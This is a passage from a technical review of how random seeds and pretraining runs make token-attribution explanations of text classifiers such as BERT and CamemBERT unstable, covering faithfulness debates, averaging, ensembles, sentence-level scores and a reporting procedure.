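Bogaert and Standaert raise an objection to their own result. Freezing treats the encoder as given, but the encoder was itself trained from random starting weights on randomly ordered data. A different pretraining run might have led to different explanations, equally stable within that run. In their view, freezing hides the sensitivity more than it reduces it. They see freezing as a division of labour that makes sense only if someone can explain the frozen encoder by other means, such as linguistic analysis.

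They could not test this themselves, because pretraining many encoders is expensive. For English, however, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) had already released 25 versions of BERT-base in *The MultiBERTs*. These differ only in their starting weights and the order of the pretraining data, and each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The researchers fine-tuned every encoder five times per task and checked how often two classifiers gave a text the same label. The fine-tuning seeds always differed, so comparing the two columns below shows the added effect of changing the encoder.

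| | Same encoder (%) | Different encoders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 97.1 | 95.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| Inference on ordinary pairs (MNLI) | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| False hypotheses from HANS | 88.3 | 81.9 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 91.5 | 89.7 |

On ordinary inference pairs, classifiers with the same encoder disagreed on 6.4% of the labels, and classifiers with different encoders disagreed on 9.9%. The fine-tuning seed alone therefore produced about two thirds of the disagreement, and changing the encoder added the rest. Changing the encoder had a larger effect on the HANS sentences, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

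Pretraining affected gender bias more than later training did. Sellam and colleagues trained five models on each encoder to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and computed a bias score for each model. The encoders' average scores had a spread of 0.11 around a mean of 0.45. The spread would have been about 0.05 if the encoder had made no difference, so pretraining accounted for roughly four fifths of the variance between these averages. To check this, they trained 25 more models on each of five encoders, and two of the encoders still differed clearly, with average scores of 0.37 and 0.57.

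Such differences are hard to detect from the pretraining loss. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) followed five of the MultiBERTs through pretraining. The average weight initially fell in two and rose in the other three, although the loss decreased at about the same rate in all five. The averages later converged, so this early difference may not have affected the finished encoders.

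These results make the objection plausible, but they concern labels and bias scores, not attributions. The 2022 comparison of attributions from ten separately pretrained BERT models did not separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, and no published study appears to have done so. A researcher could easily do this with the MultiBERTs by freezing each of the 25 encoders, training several heads on each, and comparing explanations within and between encoders. If Bogaert and Standaert are right, explanations would agree closely for heads on the same encoder and much less for heads on different ones.

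### Newer encoders and other attribution methods

Almost all the results in this section come from CamemBERT or RoBERTa and a single attribution method, LRP. Evidence on newer encoders is scarce. *Explanation Bias is a Product* is the only comparison across seeds that includes ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT with 149 million weights. Kamp, Bakker and Blok fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT with ten seeds each and applied six attribution methods. They recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in each test text, then compared the distributions of these positions between seeds using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

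The first experiment used meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. Neither BERT nor ModernBERT was more stable overall. ModernBERT was somewhat more consistent in the position of the top token (average distance 0.21, compared with 0.26 for BERT) but less consistent in the type of token (0.23, compared with 0.19).

They also tested a real task, deciding whether short English texts describe causes and effects. Both encoders learned it almost perfectly. The distances were smaller, between 0.03 and 0.15, partly because the researchers now recorded only which of three sentences contained the top token. LIME was the most consistent method across seeds. Integrated gradients did comparatively badly with BERT, as in Zafar and colleagues' tests.

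This measure can miss a lot of disagreement because it compares totals over the whole test set. Suppose one run puts the top token in the first sentence for half the texts and in the last sentence for the other half, and a second run does the reverse. The two distributions are identical and the distance is zero, even though the runs disagree on every text. The study therefore can't show whether ModernBERT's explanations of individual texts are more stable than BERT's.

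*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) altered the input text and found that explanations changed much more often for BERT and RoBERTa (flip rates of 0.48 and 0.47) than for two larger generative models with 7 and 8 billion weights (both about 0.15). The gap remained among cases where the predicted label stayed the same. However, the study did not vary the training seed, and a model that is insensitive to small changes in wording can still differ from another run of the same training.

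No one seems to have published results on how the fine-tuning seed affects ModernBERT's token scores on individual texts. It also seems that no one has repeated the experiments on decisive words, or the comparison of frozen and fully fine-tuned encoders, with an attribution method other than LRP.

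## Does instability make an explanation wrong?

Equally accurate models can have different explanations, and researchers have drawn three conclusions from this. Some hold that models with the same predictions should have the same explanation, so disagreement discredits the attribution method. Others hold that each explanation may be correct for its own model, which would make the disagreement useful information about the models. The UCLouvain group holds that researchers must describe how explanations vary over many runs before anyone relies on a single one.

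To judge these views, we need a standard for a good explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often confuse the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would think the prediction was based on reasons that played no part in it.

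An explanation can even be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because the explanations look worse when the prediction is wrong, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, nobody can tell which of the three shaded maps of the article about the socialist opposition's motion is faithful just by looking at them. The map that highlights political actors may look more sensible than the two that highlight punctuation, but that only makes it more plausible.

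### Should equal predictions have equal explanations?

The first view rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg report it as an assumption behind other researchers' tests and take no position on whether it is sound.

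Jain and Wallace (2019) used a similar argument against attention weights in *Attention is not Explanation*. Many researchers had treated these weights as a measure of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

Whether this argument applies to different seeds depends on what "the same predictions" means. If it means equal outputs on every possible input, this is the condition in implementation invariance, which two fine-tuned runs will hardly ever meet. If it means equal labels on a test set, the assumption is false. McCoy and colleagues' BERT classifiers usually agreed on ordinary sentence pairs, but some relied on word overlap much more than others. Models A and B in the two-word example agree on every available review, although one uses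 only "brilliant" and the other only "moving". Different explanations for two runs therefore do not alone show that the method is wrong.

Agreement does not show that a method is right, either. A method that always highlighted the first word of a text would be perfectly stable but useless. Gradient saliency showed a similar problem in Zafar and colleagues' results, where the top tokens for a trained head overlapped as much with those for a random head as with those for a second trained head.

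Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep looking for counterexamples, because every explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input. This approach suits the evidence on LRP. In an experiment by Loncour and colleagues, LRP correctly picked out the one decisive name, which they take as support for the method's faithfulness. For news articles, nobody knows in advance which words a model uses, so LRP could be less faithful there.

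### A separate explanation for each model

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that attention provides one explanation of a prediction, and that this explanation isn't wrong just because others exist. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights of a finished model separately for each text, and so had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

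Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds to find out how much attention varies in ordinary training. The models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, so the results may not apply to Transformer encoders. The attention weights changed little on film-review sentences but varied widely on hospital records of patients without diabetes. This made the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found for such records less remarkable.

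Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a model to keep its original predictions while using different attention weights. To compare the two sets of weights, they used each to guide a simpler network that processes every word without seeing its neighbours. On IMDB reviews, the simpler network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. But on one of the four datasets, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals. The test shows that explanations of similar predictions can differ in quality, but it measures how useful the weights are to another network, not how faithful they are to the original model.

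Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present a recent version of the second view in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. Their principle of "model relativism" requires explanations to differ when models make similar predictions through different mechanisms. They object to scoring every explanation against one fixed answer, such as the words or image regions that people consider correct, because this rewards a method for giving all models the same explanation.

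### Testing faithfulness with equally good models

The second view holds only if different explanations correspond to real differences in behaviour. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, using two tabular datasets, one on Californian house prices and one on wine quality. They trained 85 models on each and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. They explained these models' predictions with SHAP and LIME.

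One of their five tests applies to pairs of models with different top features. Each model should react more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. Models A and B pass this test. In a review containing both "brilliant" and "moving", removing "brilliant" lowers A's logit by 4 and leaves B's unchanged, and removing "moving" does the reverse.

The test can also expose a misleading difference. Model R from the earlier example has a tiny ripple in its output, and its mirror image R′ has the opposite ripple. For a review with both words, the gradients are (4, 0) for R and (0, 4) for R′, so the two models seem to depend on different words. But removing "brilliant", R's top word, lowers the logit by 1.99 in R and 2.01 in R′. The pair fails the test because the drop is slightly smaller in R.

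Most of the pairs in Spieker and colleagues' experiment failed too. On house prices, the failure rate was 76% with SHAP and 72% with LIME, and on wine it was 66% with SHAP. If both comparisons in the test were random, 75% of pairs would fail. Differences between explanations therefore identified differences in behaviour little or no better than chance. The researchers concluded that explanations often differ because of the explanation method. With LIME, the wine models almost always had the same top feature, which left nothing to test. Spieker and colleagues warn that LIME may be hiding real differences between models.

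The explanations did better when the researchers tested each model separately. On house prices, changing the top-ranked feature affected the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one in 94% of cases. On wine, the figure was 74% with SHAP and 80% with LIME. An explanation can therefore be broadly faithful to its model even if its differences from another model's explanation mean little. For instance, if two features are almost tied for first place, a small error can decide which one ranks higher.

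Spieker and colleagues leave text and deep networks to future work. Text encoders should provide many more pairs to test, because their runs often disagree on the most important word, whereas at most 12% of the pairs in this experiment had different top features. A pass would be good evidence that two encoders respond differently to the words tested. A failure would be harder to interpret. Model E in the earlier example needs only one of its two words, so removing either one leaves its output unchanged, although it uses both. Removing words also creates unnatural texts, so even a pass might reflect a difference that never matters on real texts.

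Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs with a measure called AXE. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases in the dataset most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for those cases match the prediction being explained. The researchers tested AXE on classifiers that decided by race or gender but were built to mislead SHAP or LIME. AXE gave the correct explanation the highest score in all ten comparisons. Two measures that change the inputs failed in three and seven of the ten, respectively.

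However, AXE cannot distinguish models A and B, because it uses only their predictions on existing data. Either word alone predicts every label from both models, so the explanations (4, 0) and (0, 4) would each get a perfect score for either model. Equivalent text classifiers would cause a similar problem, since they give most texts the same label. AXE also needs the same features for every case, so a researcher would first have to convert the texts into a table, for example with one column per word.

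### Three questions a user may ask

Someone looking at a highlighted text may want to know any of three things:

- why this model decided as it did;
- what in the text supports the label;
- what any good model would use.

An explanation of why this model made its decision can be correct even if models trained with other seeds have different explanations. "Brilliant" is the correct answer for model A, whatever model B does. The explanation method only has to be faithful to the model in use.

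Which words support the label depends on the text. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates faithfulness from providing a correct argument for the answer, because a model can reach the right label for a bad reason. In the two-word example, both words support the label "positive", so the explanations of models A and B are each faithful but give only part of the evidence.

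Combining several runs can help with this question, but it doesn't remove patterns peculiar to the dataset. Bogaert and colleagues (2023) averaged each word's LRP scores across 1,000 articles and kept the words that ranked in the top hundred for at least five of ten CamemBERT models. The list for news contained many verbs that introduce quotations, which are reasonable evidence of news reporting. But the researchers suspected that "parking" in the news list and *flamandes* (Flemish) in the opinion list were there only because of peculiarities in their collection.

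They then turned the patterns they saw in these lists into nine new features for a simpler classifier. Its accuracy on articles from a different newspaper rose from 76.8% to 80.6%. The combined explanations therefore seem to contain useful information about the task, although the researchers' linguistic judgement also contributed to the gain.

Seed variance makes a single run unreliable evidence of what any good model would use. Model A's explanation suggests that "brilliant" is essential, but model B is just as accurate without it. Every good model has to use at least one of the two words, but neither is indispensable. A researcher has to compare several models to discover this.

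Attribution methods can differ in what they measure. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of calculating Shapley values. The interventional version changes some inputs independently of the others, as in the earlier calculations for models A, B and C. The observational version uses the average output for real cases that share the known inputs.

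Suppose that half of all reviews contain both words and half contain neither. The average logit is then 0 across all reviews and 2 across reviews that contain "brilliant", because these always contain "moving" as well. The observational Shapley values are therefore (1, 1) for models A, B and C. The three explanations agree, but they no longer show which word each model uses. Chen and colleagues found that different versions worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery, and conclude that the right version depends on the application. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for tabular data that estimates attributions from only the data and the predictions, without access to the model. The method therefore cannot distinguish two models that make identical predictions on that data.

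### A judgment with many interchangeable reasons

The third view concerns what any good model would use. Bogaert and colleagues (2023) argue that explaining just one of many equivalent models is insufficient, because there is no reason to prefer that model to the others. They say researchers should at least check that some explanations are much more likely than others, since choosing one would be arbitrary if all were equally likely. They consider it necessary to describe this variation in order to explain the models' decisions, but do not claim that the variation makes the explanations less plausible.

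Bogaert and colleagues' main example is an automated legal judgment in which the system could offer a person on trial many explanations for the same verdict. These explanations would mean very different things to a human reader but be indistinguishable to the algorithm. The researchers think this conflicts with the requirement that a judgment be comprehensible. Giving the person only one explanation would be partly arbitrary, even if it sounded convincing. Bogaert and colleagues would be less troubled if the explanations formed a few groups, each based on a plausible reading of the law, but choosing a single explanation would still be difficult.

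A court that uses one fixed model could, in principle, still explain faithfully why that model reached its verdict. The defendant could object that an equally good model trained with a different seed would have reached the same verdict for another reason. These alternative reasons also make the verdict harder to challenge, because refuting the stated reason would not refute the others. Ganesh and colleagues argue that arbitrariness matters more in law and medicine than in hiring, because a rejected applicant can try other employers, while a defendant or patient often has no comparable alternative.

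Describing the distribution does not make the individual explanations faithful. If a method misdescribes every model, 100 runs will only describe its errors more precisely. Loncour and colleagues also point out that a distribution gives readers more information to process than a single explanation, and they leave open how it affects plausibility.

### Do people agree any better?

One reply to the legal example is that people also give different reasons for the same decision. Bogaert and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing 100 CamemBERT models with 42 French-speaking readers, 26 of them journalism students. The readers labelled ten short excerpts as news or opinion and highlighted the words that led to their choice, using three colours to show how important each word was. Each excerpt had 41 or 42 readers.

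Readers highlighted fewer words than the models' LRP scores did, usually in longer continuous passages. They also chose different kinds of words. In one opinion piece, readers focused on judgemental verbs such as *gausser* (mock) and *riposter* (retaliate), while the models' highest scores went mainly to connectives such as *toutefois* (however) and *car* (because).

Readers agreed with each other more than the models did on the single most important word, but the models tended to agree more when the comparison covered all words. The models' agreement rose as more top words were compared, and levelled off after about 60 words for news and about 20 for opinion pieces. Readers, unlike the models, were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces than on news.

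The choice of texts may have made the readers look more consistent than they would normally be. All 26 students had agreed on the label for 16 of the original 60 excerpts, and the researchers chose the ten from those 16. Even so, six readers labelled one of the news excerpts as opinion, and all six must have been among the 16 readers who joined later.

This comparison weakens the claim that models' explanations are unusually variable, but it does not settle the legal objection. People may disagree because they have different knowledge or values, and a court can ask a judge to defend a reason. Two training runs with different seeds differ only because of random choices.

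To make the formats more comparable, Bogaert and colleagues also converted the LRP scores into four levels of importance. They first used equal ranges, such as 0.75 to 1 for "very important", then adjusted the ranges for each text so that each level contained as many words as it did for the readers. Both versions increased the models' agreement on the top word and reduced their agreement over all words. This brought the models closer to the readers' pattern, especially with the adjusted ranges.

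The researchers warn that tied scores may have caused part of this change. Suppose two models explain a ten-word text. The first gives two words scores of 0.80 and 0.78, and the second gives them 0.78 and 0.80. Both models score all other words much lower. The models have different top words, and the correlation between their one-word explanations is −0.11. After the conversion, both words count as "very important" in both models. The study's procedure for ties treats each of them in turn as the top word, which raises the correlation to 0.67 although neither model has changed. These correlations also measure agreement only among readers or among models, so the two groups could have equally high values even if readers highlighted completely different words from models.

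## What can be done about it?

A developer can train a classifier several times and average the attributions. If the runs are independent and a word's attribution has a standard deviation of σ across them, the mean over M runs has a standard error of σ/√M, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. With σ = 0.2, the error is 0.063 for 10 runs and 0.02 for 100.

### Averaging attributions over runs

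If two teams each average M runs of their own, how similar will their explanations be? Assume, as in the earlier conversions, that all runs have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation r. The covariance between the two averages is rσ², and each average has a variance of σ²(1 + (M − 1)r)/M, so their correlation is

Mr / (1 + (M − 1)r)

The table applies this to correlations of 0.15 and 0.4, the approximate values for the two texts in the 2023 CamemBERT study.

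| Runs averaged by each team | r = 0.15 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reaching a correlation of 0.9 takes 51 runs for the first text and 14 for the second. Bogaert and colleagues needed about four minutes for each pass through their training data, so 51 runs of two passes each would take about seven hours on their graphics card. Explaining 1,000 articles with LRP took another four minutes per model.

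The number of runs needed to put two words in the right order depends on how close their scores are. Let Δ be the gap between the words' true mean scores, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between their scores across runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the minimum number of runs as

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

rounded up. The constant is 1.645², which corresponds to a 5% chance of getting the order wrong if the differences are normally distributed. A gap half as large as σ requires 11 runs, and a gap one tenth as large requires 271. If the gap is zero, no number of runs will settle the order, and the researcher should report a tie. The paper also advises averaging at least 25 models to bring the error rate below 1%. By the same calculation, this works only if the gap is at least 0.47σ. The paper's experiments mainly involve decision trees, but the calculation applies to any independent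 runs.

Averaging over fine-tuning seeds doesn't remove the influence of the pretrained encoder, which all the runs share. A different encoder could lead to a different average, no matter how many runs are averaged.

### When the average is the right explanation

An explanation averaged over many models can be precise and still not describe any of them. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, reconstructed a published method for finding genes linked to a disease and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. Of the top 50 genes in the averaged explanation, the closest single model had only 23 in its own top 50, and none was in the top 50 of all 20 models. Resampling changes the training data, so this is a harder test than changing the seed. But the same problem arises with models A and B from the two-word example, whose average scores, (2, 2), match neither model.

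The average is correct, however, for an ensemble that combines the two models' outputs:

½(4a − 2) + ½(4b − 2) = 2a + 2b − 2

This is model C, whose attribution is exactly (2, 2). For any number of models, the attribution of their average output is the average of their attributions if the attribution method is linear, as gradients, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are. A developer who predicts with the ensemble can therefore explain its predictions faithfully with the averaged attributions. If only one model makes the predictions, the average describes what similar models tend to use and may be wrong about that model.

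This rule requires signed scores and the same baseline for every model. It fails if each gradient is first reduced to its length, because opposite gradients cancel in the ensemble but their lengths do not. The rule also doesn't cover the UCLouvain group's version of LRP, which combines gradients with attention weights. The main drawback of an ensemble is that every prediction requires running all of its models.

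Black and colleagues developed the selective ensemble, a variant that gives no answer when its models disagree too much. Each model votes for a label, and a statistical test checks whether the winning label's lead could be due to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. With ten models and two classes, at least nine must agree for the ensemble to give an answer.

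They tested this on five tabular datasets and two image datasets. Among 24 single models trained on each tabular dataset, at least two disagreed on 57% of the test cases for German Credit, a small dataset, and on 6% to 10% for the other four. Selective ensembles of ten or more models never contradicted each other. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of cases for German Credit and 3% to 6% for the other six datasets. With 20 models, these rates fell to 17% and 1% to 4%.

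Ensembling also roughly doubled the average agreement between gradient attributions, and agreement kept rising as the ensembles grew from 5 to 20 models. This is direct evidence that averaging stabilises attributions, but the evidence doesn't cover text. The method also has a small mismatch, since the averaged gradients explain the models' average score while the label comes from a vote.

### Changing how the model is trained

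Mosbach and colleagues recommend training for longer with a corrected optimiser, which prevents failed runs but takes several times more computation. They measured the effect on accuracy, but not on attributions. Extra passes through the data should make the order of the examples matter less. However, they would not change how a model divides the weight between two words that always occur together, so the explanations of successful runs may vary almost as much as before.

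Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into an encoder whose original weights stay fixed. A common design adds only 3.6% more weights per task. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, Han, Pang and Wu (2021) trained BERT-base with ten random seeds on the small RTE task and found that accuracy varied much less with adapters than with full fine-tuning.

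Adapters can reduce accuracy, though. In results compiled by Han and colleagues, ordinary adapters did worse than full fine-tuning on eight of nine tasks, including RTE (61.7% compared with 65.7%). The two sets of results came from different sources, so something other than the adapters may explain part of the gap. First training the adapters to predict missing words in the task's own texts raised RTE accuracy to 68.6%. The study did not measure attributions. Adapters may make attributions more stable because most of the encoder stays unchanged, but the seed still determines the starting weights of the head and the adapters.

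There is better evidence for freezing the whole encoder. The UCLouvain group measured how this affects token scores and found that it made explanations more stable, although the result still depends on the encoder.

Another option is to average the weights of several runs. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals, and its explanation describes the model in use rather than a mixture of several. In the earlier example of the phrase "according to" and the news agency's name, two runs ended with weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). Their average, (0.45, 0.55), also fits every training article and uses both clues about equally.

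In a real encoder, averaging the weights of several runs works only if the runs are in the same basin. If there is a barrier between two runs, as Juneja and colleagues often found, the averaged model could be worse than either one. Training the head first made these barriers much smaller, so a developer could train the head, fine-tune several copies, average their weights and check the result on held-out texts. Juneja and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, not attributions. The closest evidence on attributions is Ley and colleagues' work on tabular data.

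### Scoring sentences instead of words

If two runs divide the credit differently among the words of one sentence, adding up the word scores removes the disagreement. *More Than Words*, by Zafar and colleagues, tested sentence scores on IMDB film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned two classifiers for each encoder and dataset, then compared the top 25% of sentences and of tokens from each classifier. With BERT on IMDB, the top sentences were identical for 53% of the reviews, while the top tokens were never identical.

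The table shows the median gain in Jaccard@25% from using sentences, multiplied by 100. The scores come from KernelSHAP, which here removed whole sentences.

| | Sentences per text | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 10 | 20 | 5 | 14 | 22 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 17 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |

Using sentences as the units made the explanations more stable for the short texts and less stable for the long ones. This suggests that much of the gain comes from having only eight or ten units to rank, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

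One effect of having few units is that KernelSHAP no longer needs to sample. A text of ten sentences has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets, fewer than the roughly 2,000 the method can evaluate, so sampling noise should largely disappear. When Zafar and colleagues explained the same model ten times, using sentences raised the median overlap between repeats by 12 to 67 points. When they instead computed token scores and added them up by sentence, the overlap changed by between −17 and +13 points, and in most cases it fell.

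The other is that Jaccard values become coarse. If the top quarter of a ten-sentence review is two sentences, the only possible values are 0, 1/3 and 1. Perfect agreement then requires only two matching choices, compared with about 58 for the words of an average review. Two random rankings would share no top sentence 62% of the time, so their median Jaccard value would be 0, compared with about 0.14 for tokens. This affects the comparison with an untrained head, where Zafar and colleagues counted a lower overlap as a success. Sentences had the lower median in 10 of 12 cases, but part of that difference could arise because sentences have a lower median even when the rankings are random.

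Integrated gradients involve no random sampling, yet adding up their scores by sentence still increased the agreement between trained models in seven of the eight cases with short texts. But it also increased the agreement with an untrained head in 10 of the 12 cases overall, so the extra stability may not reflect what the models learned. To isolate the benefit of sentences, a researcher could randomly divide each text into as many word groups as it has sentences and check whether the scores for these groups are just as stable.

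Sentence scores are also less precise than token scores. Removing the highest-scoring tokens from IMDB reviews changed BERT's predicted label after 15% of the text was gone, while removing the highest-scoring sentences changed it only after 61% was gone.

Zafar and colleagues then asked paid annotators to label texts that had no highlighting, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlighting covered 10% of the text.

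| | No highlighting | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: correct labels (%) | 87 | 80 | 84 |
| Wikipedia: correct labels (%) | 62 | 61 | 65 |

The paper describes sentences as significantly better than words, but its tests don't support this for accuracy. The p-values for the difference were 0.03 on IMDB and 0.10 on Wikipedia, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is even weaker than these values suggest, because each annotator labelled 50 texts and the tests treated every label as independent. Each condition had only 12 to 15 people. On IMDB, annotators did best with no highlighting.

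### Using a simpler model

Some models' training does not depend on the random seed. To tell news from opinion, Bogaert and colleagues (2023) also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportions of adjectives, numbers, quotation marks and first-person pronouns. Its training always converges to the same solution, so every run gives identical explanations. It is also much faster, taking half a second to fit and four seconds instead of four minutes to explain 1,000 articles.

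However, the regression was less accurate than CamemBERT, getting 88.9% of the test articles right compared with about 95% to 96% for a typical CamemBERT run. It therefore made more than twice as many errors. Adding nine features based on patterns in CamemBERT's explanations raised its accuracy to 89.6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The researchers found these patterns in explanations of the same test articles, so even this small gain may be slightly overstated.

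Articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, provide a better test. The gain there, described earlier, was significant, and the explanations stayed just as stable. But the simpler model scored 80.6%, still far behind the best CamemBERT model's 90.5%.

Even if a model gives the same explanation on every run, another explanation may be equally good. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to data on gene activity in tumours and healthy tissue, using 100 ways of splitting the data and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits, but never for weakly regularised models. A developer who chooses a simple model so that explanations don't vary with the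 random seed still has to check whether they depend on the model's settings.

Loncour and colleagues recommend simpler models where they are as accurate as encoders. A developer can check this with little effort by training a simple model before fine-tuning an encoder. If the simple model is much less accurate, whether to accept the extra errors depends on what the explanations are for.

### Building the explanation into training

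A 2026 proposal would decide during training what an explanation can refer to. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that ordinary training gives a model no reason to support the explanations that researchers later try to extract from it. They built Steerling-8B, a generative language model with 8 billion weights, around a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The score for an output word y is a sum:

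score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't explain. During training, the program also masks words at random, so the model learns to respond when a word is missing. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs that ordinary word removal creates.

Madsen and colleagues present this as an answer to the Rashomon effect, because every run uses the same concepts, the same way of representing a missing word and the same formula for dividing up the output. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but one run could still attribute most of the output to one concept while another attributes it to a related one. To find out how often this happens, a researcher would have to train several such models with different seeds and compare their concept scores.

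The concepts need a very large amount of labelled training data. The model scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. It is a generator, not a fine-tuned encoder.

Masking would be easier to adapt to a text classifier. In the two-word example, suppose training also included positive reviews with either "brilliant" or "moving" masked, still labelled "positive". Models A and B would no longer fit the data, because each relies on one word and gives the wrong label when that word is masked. Training would therefore push all runs to use both words. This could make explanations more stable, but it would also change what the models learn, so a developer would have to check accuracy again.

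### A procedure for reporting explanations

None of these remedies guarantees a single explanation, so a report should show how much the explanations vary. The steps below build on the procedure in the UCLouvain studies and add checks for the weaknesses described earlier.

1. **Train several runs.** Change only the seed and keep every run that trained successfully. Ten runs are enough to reveal serious disagreement, but the formulas above may call for 50 or more to get a stable average. Repeating the explanation of one model is no substitute. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which studied models of student data from four online courses, changing the model's seed altered the importance scores far more than changing the explanation method's seed.

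2. **Check that the models are equivalent.** Decide in advance how large a difference in accuracy is acceptable, and compare the models on the same test texts with a paired test. If only some of the runs will be used, select them on validation data, not on the test set.

3. **Select compatible texts.** Use texts that all the models label the same way, and state how many texts this excludes. If the models split on an important text, report the split and analyse the explanations for each label separately.

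4. **Report agreement with two baselines.** Bogaert and colleagues recommend the correlation between each run and the mean of the others, with a confidence interval. Compare this with the value for random scores and with the agreement between trained models and models with an untrained head. Use several untrained heads, because a single one can be misleading. In Zafar and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, one untrained head happened to be right 94% of the time, while five others ranged from 6% to 71%.

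5. **Show the spread for each word.** A box plot of each word's scores shows which words the runs agree on and which they dispute. For a long article, plot only the words that rank near the top in at least some runs. Check for groups of similar explanations too, because an average can hide them. If the method uses random sampling, explain each model several times and separate this noise from the differences between models.

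6. **Test disputed words by removing them.** For each run, measure how far the logit for the predicted label falls when a disputed word is masked, and compare the falls with the word's scores. For models A, B and C, the scores for "brilliant" are 4, 0 and 2, and removing the word lowers the logit by 4, 0 and 2, so the disagreement reflects a real difference between the models. If the falls are unrelated to the scores, the attribution method may be at fault, or other words may be making up for the missing one. Removing the disputed words in pairs helps to tell these apart. In model E, which needs only one of its two words, removing either has no effect, but removing both lowers the logit by 4.
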